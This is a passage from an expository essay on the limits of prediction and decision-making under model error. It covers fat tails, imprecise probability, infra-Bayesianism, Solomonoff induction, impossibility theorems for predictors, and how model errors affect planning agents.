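Following the rules of a probabilistic model can't show that its list of possibilities is complete or describes them in the right way. This applies to human planners as much as to machines. Savage didn't think this limit made the theory useless, because people have a lot of practice at choosing small worlds and mostly agree about them. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King later criticised the whole axiomatic approach in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. Savage's son replied in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) by quoting his father's discussion of when to look before you leap and when to cross a bridge only on reaching it.

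### Probabilities that nobody can measure

*Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (Knight, 1921) distinguishes risk, where people can measure the probabilities of the outcomes, from true uncertainty, where nobody can. An insurer with records of thousands of similar houses can measure the risk of fire. Investors in the first company of its kind have no such records. If one gives the company a 10% chance of success and another gives it 40%, there are no similar cases to show which estimate is closer.

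A probabilistic model can't supply the missing frequency for a one-off event, and its results may depend mostly on a number somebody guessed. An investor can still form degrees of belief about such events and be good at it. One can score a forecaster's probabilities for many unrelated one-off events together, and a good record is a reason to trust the next forecast, though a weaker one if the next event is unlike anything in the record.

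### Rare events of large effect

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, is concerned with fat-tailed quantities, whose extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review, gives earthquakes, floods, financial markets, pandemics and wars as examples. Suppose an insurer's losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed pattern, with a tail exponent of 1.13 and a smallest loss of €1 million. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. Then:

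Average loss: 1.13/0.13 ≈ €8.7 million
Share of losses below the average: 1 − 8.7^(−1.13) ≈ 91%
Share of the total due to the largest 1 in 1,000 losses: 0.001^(1 − 1/1.13) ≈ 45%

There is a 90% chance that an insurer's record of 100 losses includes none of those largest losses, so the average of the record will usually be much too low. Taleb and colleagues calculate in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that it would take 10¹⁴ such losses to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a normally distributed quantity. Taleb gives the number as 10¹¹ in his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which is still far more than any insurer will have. If the exponent is 1 or less, the losses have no finite average.

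In such cases, a probabilistic model can't determine the average from past data alone. Even a long record with no extreme events doesn't confirm a model without fat tails, because one such event can refute it. But the Pareto distribution is itself a probabilistic model, and it is useful to anyone who can limit their exposure. If the insurer pays at most €20 million per loss, its average payout is about €3.5 million, and a record of 1,000 losses will typically give that figure to within 4%.

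### Longer lists and a reserve for "something else"

The obvious remedy for misspecification is to consider more hypotheses. If the agent with the coin starts by treating every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely, Laplace's method gives a forecast of 901/2,002, or 45.0%, after the same 2,000 flips. The hypotheses don't have to include the truth. In *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026), the truth is a continuous curve and the hypotheses are step functions, so all of them can be false. Belief still approaches the truth, because a step function with enough small steps can come as close to the curve as one likes.

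This weakens the argument that because all models are imperfect (premise 2), an agent can't perform much better than humans. How much a false model hurts performance depends on how far its best hypothesis is from the truth, and a machine that can consider more hypotheses than a person may have one that is closer.

Longer lists of hypotheses need more data and computing power, and in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment they made a misspecified learner worse. A long list can also omit a whole kind of hypothesis. Laplace's method, for example, allows for any chance of heads but assumes that the chance never changes. Suppose a coin produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the start of each long run, the method gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just stopped coming up, and it favours that side for the first third of the run. Adding every pattern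 that a computer could produce would cover this coin, but nobody can compute the resulting forecasts.

An agent can instead reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose it gives 49.5% to each of the original hypotheses about the 45% coin and 1% to "something else", which it treats as a forecast of 50%. After about 100 typical flips, "something else" is the most likely of the three. After 2,000 flips, the agent forecasts 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.27. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) discusses similar learning procedures that stay open to new concepts. But Bayes' rule can't update "something else" until someone decides what it predicts, and 50% was an arbitrary choice. The agent can also learn that its listed hypotheses are poor without finding a better one.

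### Checking the model against new data

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, but an agent can also compare its forecasts with what happens. If the chance of heads were 60%, 2,000 flips should produce about 1,200 heads, with a standard deviation of about 22. The actual count of 900 is nearly 14 standard deviations below that. An agent that makes this check will reject the 60% hypothesis, even though Bayes' rule made it almost certain of it, and can then look for another.

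Continued learning also helps when the world changes. An agent that remembers only the last flip, and predicts the same result again, is wrong only nine times in the first 1,023 flips of the coin that produces longer and longer runs. With an ordinary coin, however, the agent would lose useful evidence by forgetting earlier flips. Checking a model also takes time, and when losses are fat-tailed, an agent may see no sign that its model is wrong until a disaster happens.

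### Sets of probabilities

An agent that can't justify a single probability can use a whole set of them. The philosopher Isaac Levi called certain sets of this kind credal sets, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory on them, known as imprecise probability. A common rule is to work out the worst expected result of each action over the whole set and choose the action whose worst result is best. Suppose the builder with the unfinished roof knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%:

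Cover the roof: cost €40
Leave it uncovered: expected damage between €20 and €50

The worst expected result without a cover is €50, so the builder pays for the cover. This caution is expensive if the chance of rain is really 20%.

With some sets of permitted probabilities, the agent also never learns. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between two slot machines. One pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both at every turn. The cautious agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if the first has been paying better, because the mechanism could lower the first machine's probability to 0.3 at any turn. A Bayesian who considered all the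 permitted probabilities equally likely would also choose the second machine, so the set gives no advantage here over that starting belief.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Appel and Kosoy argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that no agent could handle a list of hypotheses that included an exact description of the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, which they helped to develop, therefore uses hypotheses that each describe only part of the world and give a set of probabilities for the rest. A household robot could have fairly exact probabilities for what happens when it moves a cup, but only a broad set for what people will do. The robot learns which partial descriptions fit its observations and prepares for the worst outcome they allow.

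Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can learn in this way for two families of problems. Its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the regret per round is about a tenth as large. But they measure regret against the best result that the true partial description guarantees, not against the best possible agent. If the description guarantees 0.4 per round, an agent that earns 0.4 has no regret, even if an agent that knew more could earn 0.7.

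Their algorithm would take too long to run on large problems. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case where everything is linear. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve them in a practical amount of time as they grow, unless P = NP. Partial hypotheses don't require a complete description of the world, but learning them can still be intractable.

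Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on another pair of slot machines. One machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine sometimes also cost the player 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for both kinds of world. Regret in this test is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world:

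| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most catastrophes in the risky worlds but reduced reward in the safe ones. The better machine yields 0.4 more per turn on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from passing it up 99 times. The Bayesian agent that did so badly had considered the true hypothesis but initially gave it a probability of only 1%, so the comparison tested bad starting probabilities, not misspecification. A Bayesian agent that started at 50% might also have avoided the trap, but the comparison doesn't include one.

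### Having to act anyway

Bayesians reply to all of these objections that an agent has to act, and so must weigh the possible outcomes somehow. The builder can decline to name a chance of rain but still has to cover the roof or leave it open. If only expected cost matters, covering it is the better choice only when the chance of rain is above 40%. By preparing for the worst, the builder acts just like someone who believes the chance is 50%.

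But a set of probabilities doesn't always lead to the same choices as a single one. Suppose someone offers to buy or sell a ticket for 35 cents that pays €1 if it rains. An agent whose probabilities of rain range from 20% to 50% refuses to buy because the ticket may be worth only 20 cents, and refuses to sell because it may be worth 50. An agent with a single probability would expect to gain from one of the two trades, unless its probability was exactly 35%. Savage suspected that theories in which an agent can't rank some of its options would lose a lot of power and gain little realism, but thought that only a serious attempt at such a theory could settle the question.

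As the Bayesian reply points out, an agent that declines to give a probability still has to choose, but that doesn't make the probabilities it uses accurate. After 2,000 flips, the agent that is sure the chance of heads is 60% would pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and would lose 10 cents per ticket on average.

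## Proofs that no predictor succeeds everywhere

An agent that considers only a few hypotheses can become certain of a false one, so ideally it would consider them all. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, that includes every computable hypothesis, meaning every one that a computer program can express. The method has a strong guarantee of accuracy, but no computer can carry it out. Several proofs show that any predictor that a computer can run, or that is part of the world it predicts, must fail at something.

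### Solomonoff induction

The data are a string of bits (0s and 1s), which can encode anything from coin flips to weather records. A hypothesis is a program that computes the probability of the next bit from the bits so far. If the shortest version of the program is K bits long, its starting weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. Bayes' rule then updates the weights.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. The programs "repeat 01 forever" and "write 01 four times, then only 1s" fit equally well. If the first is 20 bits long and the second is 40, Solomonoff induction gives the first 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight, so it strongly favours 0 as the next bit.

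Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the guarantee. Suppose the bits come from a computable source whose shortest program has K bits. At every step, take the difference between Solomonoff's probability and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over all time, is at most

K × ln 2 / 2

plus a constant that is the same for every source. For K = 1,000, the formula gives about 347. The squares are the e² terms of the Brier score, the part of the error that a better model could remove. Leaving the constant aside, over a million forecasts they would add at most 0.00035 per forecast to a perfect forecaster's score.

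The bound follows from the logarithmic penalty. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction* that a Bayesian's total penalty exceeds that of any listed hypothesis by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. For a weight of 2^(−1,000), this is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. The expected excess on each forecast is at least twice the squared error, so the squared errors add up to at most half of 693, or about 347.

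K covers everything in the data, including parts nobody wants to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling colour films from black-and-white ones. The rule is simple, but a program that gives realistic probabilities for whole films would be enormous, so the bound is nearly useless. They prove a better bound for such cases. If the rule takes k bits and runs within a fixed time limit, the total squared error on the labels alone grows only slightly faster than k³, however complicated the films are.

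The guarantee also depends on the source being computable. Sterkenburg points out that this is an assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computer program can learn every computable pattern. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam took to be an attempt to specify a "universal learning machine", as Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. The proof is a recipe for a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor:

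1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first bit is 1.
2. If the answer is above 50%, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Show the predictor the bits so far, ask about the next one and apply the same rule, and so on forever.

A program can follow this recipe by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never assigns more than 50% to the bit that comes next, so its Brier score is at least 0.25 on every bit, no better than assigning 50% every time. A predictor that outputs a bit instead of probabilities is wrong every time.

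Here is the recipe applied to Laplace's method, which treats every chance of a 1 as equally likely at first:

| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |

Laplace's method never learns the sequence 101010…, although the pattern is simple. We could add a test for alternating bits, but the improved predictor would fail on some other sequence.

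Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. A computer can approximate its probabilities, and the approximations eventually converge to the right values, but there is no general way to tell how close they are at any given time. Anyone making a forecast has to stop the approximation at some point. Sterkenburg explains that if a program decides when to stop, the result is another computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence it fails to learn. He adds that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of programming language, so Solomonoff induction gives little guidance about which predictor to build.

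Putnam's proof shows that there is a sequence on which the predictor fails, but not that the predictor will ever encounter it. To produce that sequence on purpose, something has to work out each forecast and then do the opposite, which an opponent in a game might do but the weather doesn't.

### How complex a good predictor has to be

A more modest aim is to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) works out what this would take. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. In the paper, a predictor has learned a sequence once it makes no further mistakes. It can use unlimited time, memory and data to reach that point.

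The sequence that a predictor always gets wrong is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor takes 5,000 bits and the code for reversing its predictions takes 100, the sequence has a complexity of at most 5,100 bits, so this predictor can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 5,100. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also proves that slightly more than n is enough.

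This doesn't prevent simple predictors from learning some very complex sequences. A predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s. Legg describes another short program that learns every sequence whose nth bit can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For the 100th bit, a computer doing a billion billion steps per second would need 40,000 years to reach that limit. Only sequences that take even longer to compute can require a complex predictor, and we are unlikely to meet them. The short program isn't practical, because it tries every program of up to n bits, so computing time constrains real agents more than the complexity of the predictor does.

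Legg's last theorem shows that, for any complexity level above roughly 1,000 bits, no consistent system of axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorem shows that no learning method is best in all possible worlds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum et al., 2023) describes the version that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. In this version, every learner is right exactly 50% of the time on unseen cases, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

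Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and now faces three new ones. There are eight possible sets of answers to the new questions. If all eight are equally likely, every method gets 1.5 answers right on average, including one that always picks whichever answer has been rarer so far.

The theorem depends on treating all eight as equally likely, whatever the learner has already seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If every sequence of sky colours is equally likely, the sky is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

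Almost all the worlds in this average have no patterns to learn. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Our world does have patterns, which is why a file of weather records can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues therefore argue that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems the real world contains and how well a learner's assumptions suit them. A learner must favour some kinds of world over others, but this does not hurt its predictions if it favours the kind we live in.

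### Predictors inside the world they predict

In all these proofs, the predictor observes a sequence from outside. Real predictors are part of the world, which creates further difficulties when they predict themselves or anyone who reacts to them.

The philosopher Karl Popper used one of these difficulties against the idea that history follows predictable laws. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that:

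- The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
- We can't predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by scientific methods.
- So we can't predict the future course of human history.

The argument for the middle step is that anyone who could say today what they will discover next year would already have discovered it. Popper thought this applied to any scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine.

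Popper's argument is about the content of discoveries, so we can still estimate the probability that someone will find a cure for a disease by 2040 without knowing what the cure will be. A predictor can also foresee what someone else will discover if it already knows the answer, as a teacher can with a pupil. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine predicting discoveries that it has made before humans do.

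Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. If Alice is determined to defy any prediction about whether she will have tea or coffee, she will have coffee when someone announces that she will have tea. Scriven held that keeping the prediction secret would not solve the problem, because Alice could have the same data, laws and computing power as the predictor. She could then work out the prediction herself and do the opposite.

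David Lewis and Jane Richardson found the gap in this argument a year later. The predictor has to work out what Alice will do, which includes her calculation about the predictor. Alice has to work out what the predictor will conclude, which includes its calculation about her. Suppose each needs one second more than the other:

Predictor's time ≥ Alice's time + 1
Alice's time ≥ predictor's time + 1

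No pair of times satisfies both conditions. Scriven assumed that the predictor and Alice could both have enough time, but each may need more time than the other has. If only the predictor can finish, it can predict Alice correctly, and if only Alice can finish, she can defy the prediction. A machine that computes much faster than a person may therefore be able to predict what that person will do, if it has the data and keeps its forecast secret.

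Wolpert (2007) proved a more general limit in *Physical limits of inference*. He defined an inference device as anything in the universe that can be set up to address a question and then gives a yes-or-no answer, whether by observing, remembering or predicting. Every such device has at least one question it can't be relied on to answer correctly. The simplest example is "Will your answer to this question be no?", which the device gets wrong whether it answers yes or no.

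Two devices also can't always predict each other. Suppose one computer is programmed to give the same answer as a second, and the second is programmed to give the opposite answer to the first. They can't both succeed. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states more generally that no two devices can "strongly infer" each other, which roughly means working out the other's answer to every question.

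These limits don't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and would apply even to a device that could solve problems no computer can. They would therefore apply to Laplace's demon if it were part of the universe. But the theorem guarantees only one unanswerable question per device, so a device that fails at a question about its own answer could still predict every eclipse.

### Players who learn each other's strategies

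People and machines often have to predict opponents who are trying to predict them. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bill each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, otherwise Bill wins. If they play every day, each can look for patterns in the other's choices. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who use Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other if each initially gives the other's true strategy a probability above zero, a condition they called a "grain of truth".

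This condition is hard to meet. Suppose Ann and Bill each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Ann estimates Bill's probability, and unless her estimate is exactly 50%, she has a single best move. She therefore plays heads on some days and tails on others, depending on what Bill has done. Bill does the same, but each had assumed that the other would not play this way. Their models are misspecified because both players act optimally on them. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, writes that it is as though each were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

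Nachbar's published article (2005) generalises the example. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs have all three of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict any strategy they had considered possible.
- Each player has a best strategy that the other considers possible.
- The strategies that players consider possible are sufficiently diverse.

The proof pairs each strategy Ann might use with what Nachbar calls its "evil twin", a strategy for Bill that would make hers a bad choice once she had learned to predict him. If Ann's beliefs are diverse enough to include the evil twins of her own strategies, none of those strategies can be her best choice. The result holds even if players randomise and accept slightly less than the best possible payoff.

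*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves a result that holds whatever the players believe and however they learn. In the paper's example, Ann and Bill each play heads or tails and bet treats instead of money. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. Bill buys Ann an ice cream if both play heads and a milkshake if both play tails. Ann buys Bill a coke if only she plays heads and a bag of chips if only he does.

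Suppose Bill thinks there is a 12.7% chance that Ann will play heads. If he is perfectly rational, he will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him:

0.127 × (buying an ice cream) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a milkshake)

If Bill's tastes could be anywhere within a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. So Bill and Ann each choose one side of the coin with certainty. If both could predict the other's choice, the one about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be making a bad forecast.

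This simple version assumes that the players care only about today's game. Foster and Young prove that the conclusion also holds for players who plan ahead, if the uncertainty about payoffs is small. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of their forecast probabilities never falls to zero. According to the published abstract, forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of periods.

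The proof relies on the players being perfectly rational. If Ann and Bill were willing to give up a tiny amount of value, they could each toss a coin, and a forecast of 50% would then be exactly right. Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may see regularities that the players can't exploit. With some learning methods, for example, the long-run share of heads converges even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

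### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Scriven's argument and the matching-pennies problem both involve someone who responds to a definite prediction by doing something else. Probabilities offer a way to avoid this problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random.

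A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the oracle would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability that the program outputs 1 is exactly 50%, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. That probability is correct even though nobody can predict the program's next output. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can do this for all such questions at once, and that two players who consult it in ordinary matching pennies will each play heads half the time.

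In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the class. Players can therefore expect their opponents to be as sophisticated as themselves and still learn to predict them.

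This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems. Nachbar's proof requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the same class, and some of the new strategies have none. Foster and Young's proof requires payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, and Wyeth and colleagues don't allow such payoffs. Their oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that heads and tails are worth exactly the same.

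The solution has two drawbacks. No computer can run a reflective oracle, though some can be approximated in the same limited sense as Solomonoff induction. All the players also have to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people in general. They suggest this assumption might be more reasonable for members of a common culture.

Forecasters who announce their predictions can use a simpler method, which is to choose a forecast that will still be true after people react to it. Suppose a traffic service announces the chance of a jam on a motorway, and some drivers stay away if the chance is high. The true chance is 0.9 − 0.6 × the announced chance:

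Announce 90%: the true chance is 0.9 − 0.54 = 36%
Announce 56.25%: the true chance is 0.9 − 0.3375 = 56.25%

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions vary smoothly with it. When the forecast is a single probability, the true chance can't be below an announced 0% or above an announced 100%. If the true chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes, the two must therefore be equal for at least one forecast. Alice's reaction jumps at 50%. She never has tea if the announced chance is above 50% and always has it otherwise, so no announced forecast about her is right.

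Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. They proved that a developer can find such a model by repeatedly retraining on new data, as long as people don't react too strongly. The traffic service could do the same by repeatedly announcing the true chance that resulted from its previous announcement. If it first announced 90%, it would then announce 36%, 68%, 49%, 61% and so on, approaching 56.25%.

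A stable forecast can be uninformative. A stable forecast of 56.25% has an average Brier score of 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. There may also be more than one stable forecast. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, but the same bank might survive if the forecaster called it safe. Whoever chooses between these forecasts therefore helps decide whether the bank fails.

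### Whether the proofs separate humans from machines

None of these proofs puts a limit on machines that doesn't also apply to humans, unless one adds an assumption about human minds:

| Result | Applies to | What would exempt people |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's argument and Legg's theorem | Every computable predictor | Human prediction isn't computable |
| No free lunch | Every learner | People have knowledge about our world that machines can't get |
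| Popper's argument | Anyone predicting their own discoveries | People can know a discovery before they make it |
| Wolpert's theorem | Every inference device in the universe | Human minds aren't part of the physical universe |
| Nachbar's and Foster and Young's theorems | Rational players who learn from each other's actions | People have some other way to know what an opponent will do |

The best-known defenders of the assumption about computability are the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human minds can't be computer programs. They relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They held that people can see that such a statement is true when a machine working from the axioms can't prove it. The usual objection is that the statement is sure to be true only if the axioms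 are consistent, and people have no infallible way to know whether axioms complicated enough to describe their own reasoning are consistent.

Even if human thought weren't computable, people would predict better than machines only if they could use that uncomputable ability to forecast things that matter and machines couldn't imitate the results. People would also still face some limits of this kind. Sterkenburg points out that for any predictor with access to an oracle for uncomputable problems, the same argument produces a sequence that defeats it and can be computed with the same oracle. Wolpert explicitly counts the scientist's brain as part of the device.

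The no free lunch theorem allows for a human advantage, because evolution may have given people assumptions that suit our world. But a machine can acquire similar assumptions from its designers or its training data. We have to measure how far a machine has done this, because we can't deduce it from the theorem.

Humans have one practical advantage over machines when an opponent is trying to make their predictions fail. An opponent who obtains a copy of a program can run it, see what it will predict and do the opposite, but nobody can yet copy a brain. A machine can have the same protection if its owner keeps the program secret.

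## How errors in a model cost an agent performance

Premise 3 is that imperfect models cap what any agent can achieve. The impossibility proofs don't show how low the cap would be, because a predictor that must fail at some question may still perform almost as well as one that doesn't. To estimate the cap, we need to know how much performance an agent loses for a given error in its model. The best-known result on this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to collect as much reward as they can.

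### Errors that add up along a plan

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, compares the real world with a model of it. At each step, an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. The agent follows the same policy in the real world and in the model. The lemma has three terms:

- n is the number of steps in the plan.
- r is the largest error in the model's prediction of the reward for a single step.
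- m is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If two states really have chances of 70% and 30%, and the model gives 69% and 31%, m is 0.01.

The model's forecast of the total reward is then wrong by at most

r × n + m × n(n − 1)/2

The second part grows with roughly the square of the plan's length, because a mistake about an early step affects the predicted rewards for all later steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that for long plans this limit is far too high. It assumes that the model can misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They instead work out how much probability the real and predicted futures must still share, which is at least 99% after one step, 98.01% after two, and so on. For m = 0.01 and no error in the rewards, the limits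 are:

| Steps in the plan | Highest possible reward | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

An error of 1% per step can therefore ruin a 1,000-step forecast. The upper limit on the forecast error cannot be reduced, because some cases reach it. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking permanently at each step. Over 100 steps the machine earns 100, but the model predicts 63.4.

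This error reduces the agent's reward only if it changes a choice. If the alternative is a second machine that reliably earns 0.5 per step, the agent still picks the first. If the second machine earns 0.7 per step, the agent picks it and gets 70 instead of 100. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that follows the best plan according to its model loses at most twice the forecast error. The limit is twice the error because the model may underrate the best plan and also overrate another.

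### Why a shorter plan can be better

The agent in this example would have chosen correctly if it had planned only 10 steps ahead. Its model predicts 9.6 for the first machine over that period and 7 for the second.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that agents with inaccurate models often do better by planning less far ahead. They generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions. In each, an agent estimated a model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions, then computed the best policy for that model. To vary how far ahead the agent planned, they changed the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead.

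Every policy was judged in the real world with a discount factor of 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning averaged no more than 0.65, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead. The best factor rose as the agents got more data.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If only the next reward counts and the agent knows the rewards, just one policy can be the best, whatever the model predicts about later states. If rewards far enough in the future also count, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be the best, depending on the model's probabilities. The more policies that could be the best, the more likely an error in the model is to make a poor one look best.

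This is a case of the "optimizer's curse". Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and a model's ratings of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the plan with the highest rating is overrated by 2.5 points. With 10,000 plans, it is overrated by 3.9 points, so the more plans an agent compares, the further its chosen plan falls short of its rating on average.

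*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that searching had both good and bad effects on simulated robots' performance. The robots' planners look for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the planner's scoring method ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes, but only 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions, which is hardly better than chance. Searching four times as many plans improved real results only in environments where the model ranked plans well, and the improvement was clear for only one of the models.

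Lawrence's remark that more computing power doesn't help when uncertainty dominates is therefore right about some planners, but more computing power can also reduce the error. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave an agent an accurate simulator but limited how many futures it could simulate. When they raised the limit from 5,000 to 100,000, the agent scored higher and the best planning depth increased.

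### Replanning after each observation

An agent rarely has to carry out a long plan without checking its progress. Suppose a boat's pilot doesn't know about a current that pushes the boat 1 metre sideways for every 100 metres it travels. Without corrections, the boat is 100 metres off course after 10 kilometres. If the pilot checks its position every 500 metres and steers back towards the line, the boat is never more than about 5 metres off, even though the pilot still doesn't know about the current.

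In model predictive control, an agent plans several steps ahead, takes only the first step, observes the result and plans again. For systems that follow linear equations, *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) proves that the effect of a forecast error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps ahead being forecast. If the effect halves with each step, an error in the forecast for ten steps ahead has about a thousandth of the effect of the same error about the present, and the agent will have replanned ten times before it reaches that step.

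*Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) finds the same pattern in decision problems whose rules change over time. Distant forecasts still help on balance if their errors grow more slowly than exponentially. Errors in chaotic systems grow exponentially, so this finding doesn't apply to those systems.

Replanning can also help when the model is crude. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system that carries out multi-step procedures in generated video. Its success rate was 14.7% when the planner was given only its own past instructions, and 33.3% when it was also shown what had happened.

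But an agent that replans may still fail if each plan is too short. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks, which took an expert between 16 and 53 steps:

| | Plans of 5 steps | Plans of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No new observations | 23% success | 36% success |
| Replanning after every step | 30% success | 52% success |

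Longer plans helped here, although the model's errors had more time to build up. They took six times as much computation, but even with equal computation they succeeded 47% of the time with replanning. Giving the arm intermediate targets five steps ahead worked best, raising success to 76% with short plans. These targets came from an expert's demonstration, and the robot could not find them itself.

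An agent can perform poorly even with a perfect model. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly, success with five-step plans still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. With the learned model, the agent succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps. The planner preferred actions that brought the arm closer to the target, but some tasks require a detour first.

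### Being right about what affects the choice

A model that overestimates every route's travel time by ten minutes still identifies the fastest route. Jia and colleagues note that an error shared by all the options doesn't change which one the agent chooses. Many other errors are also harmless because they concern things irrelevant to the agent's goals.

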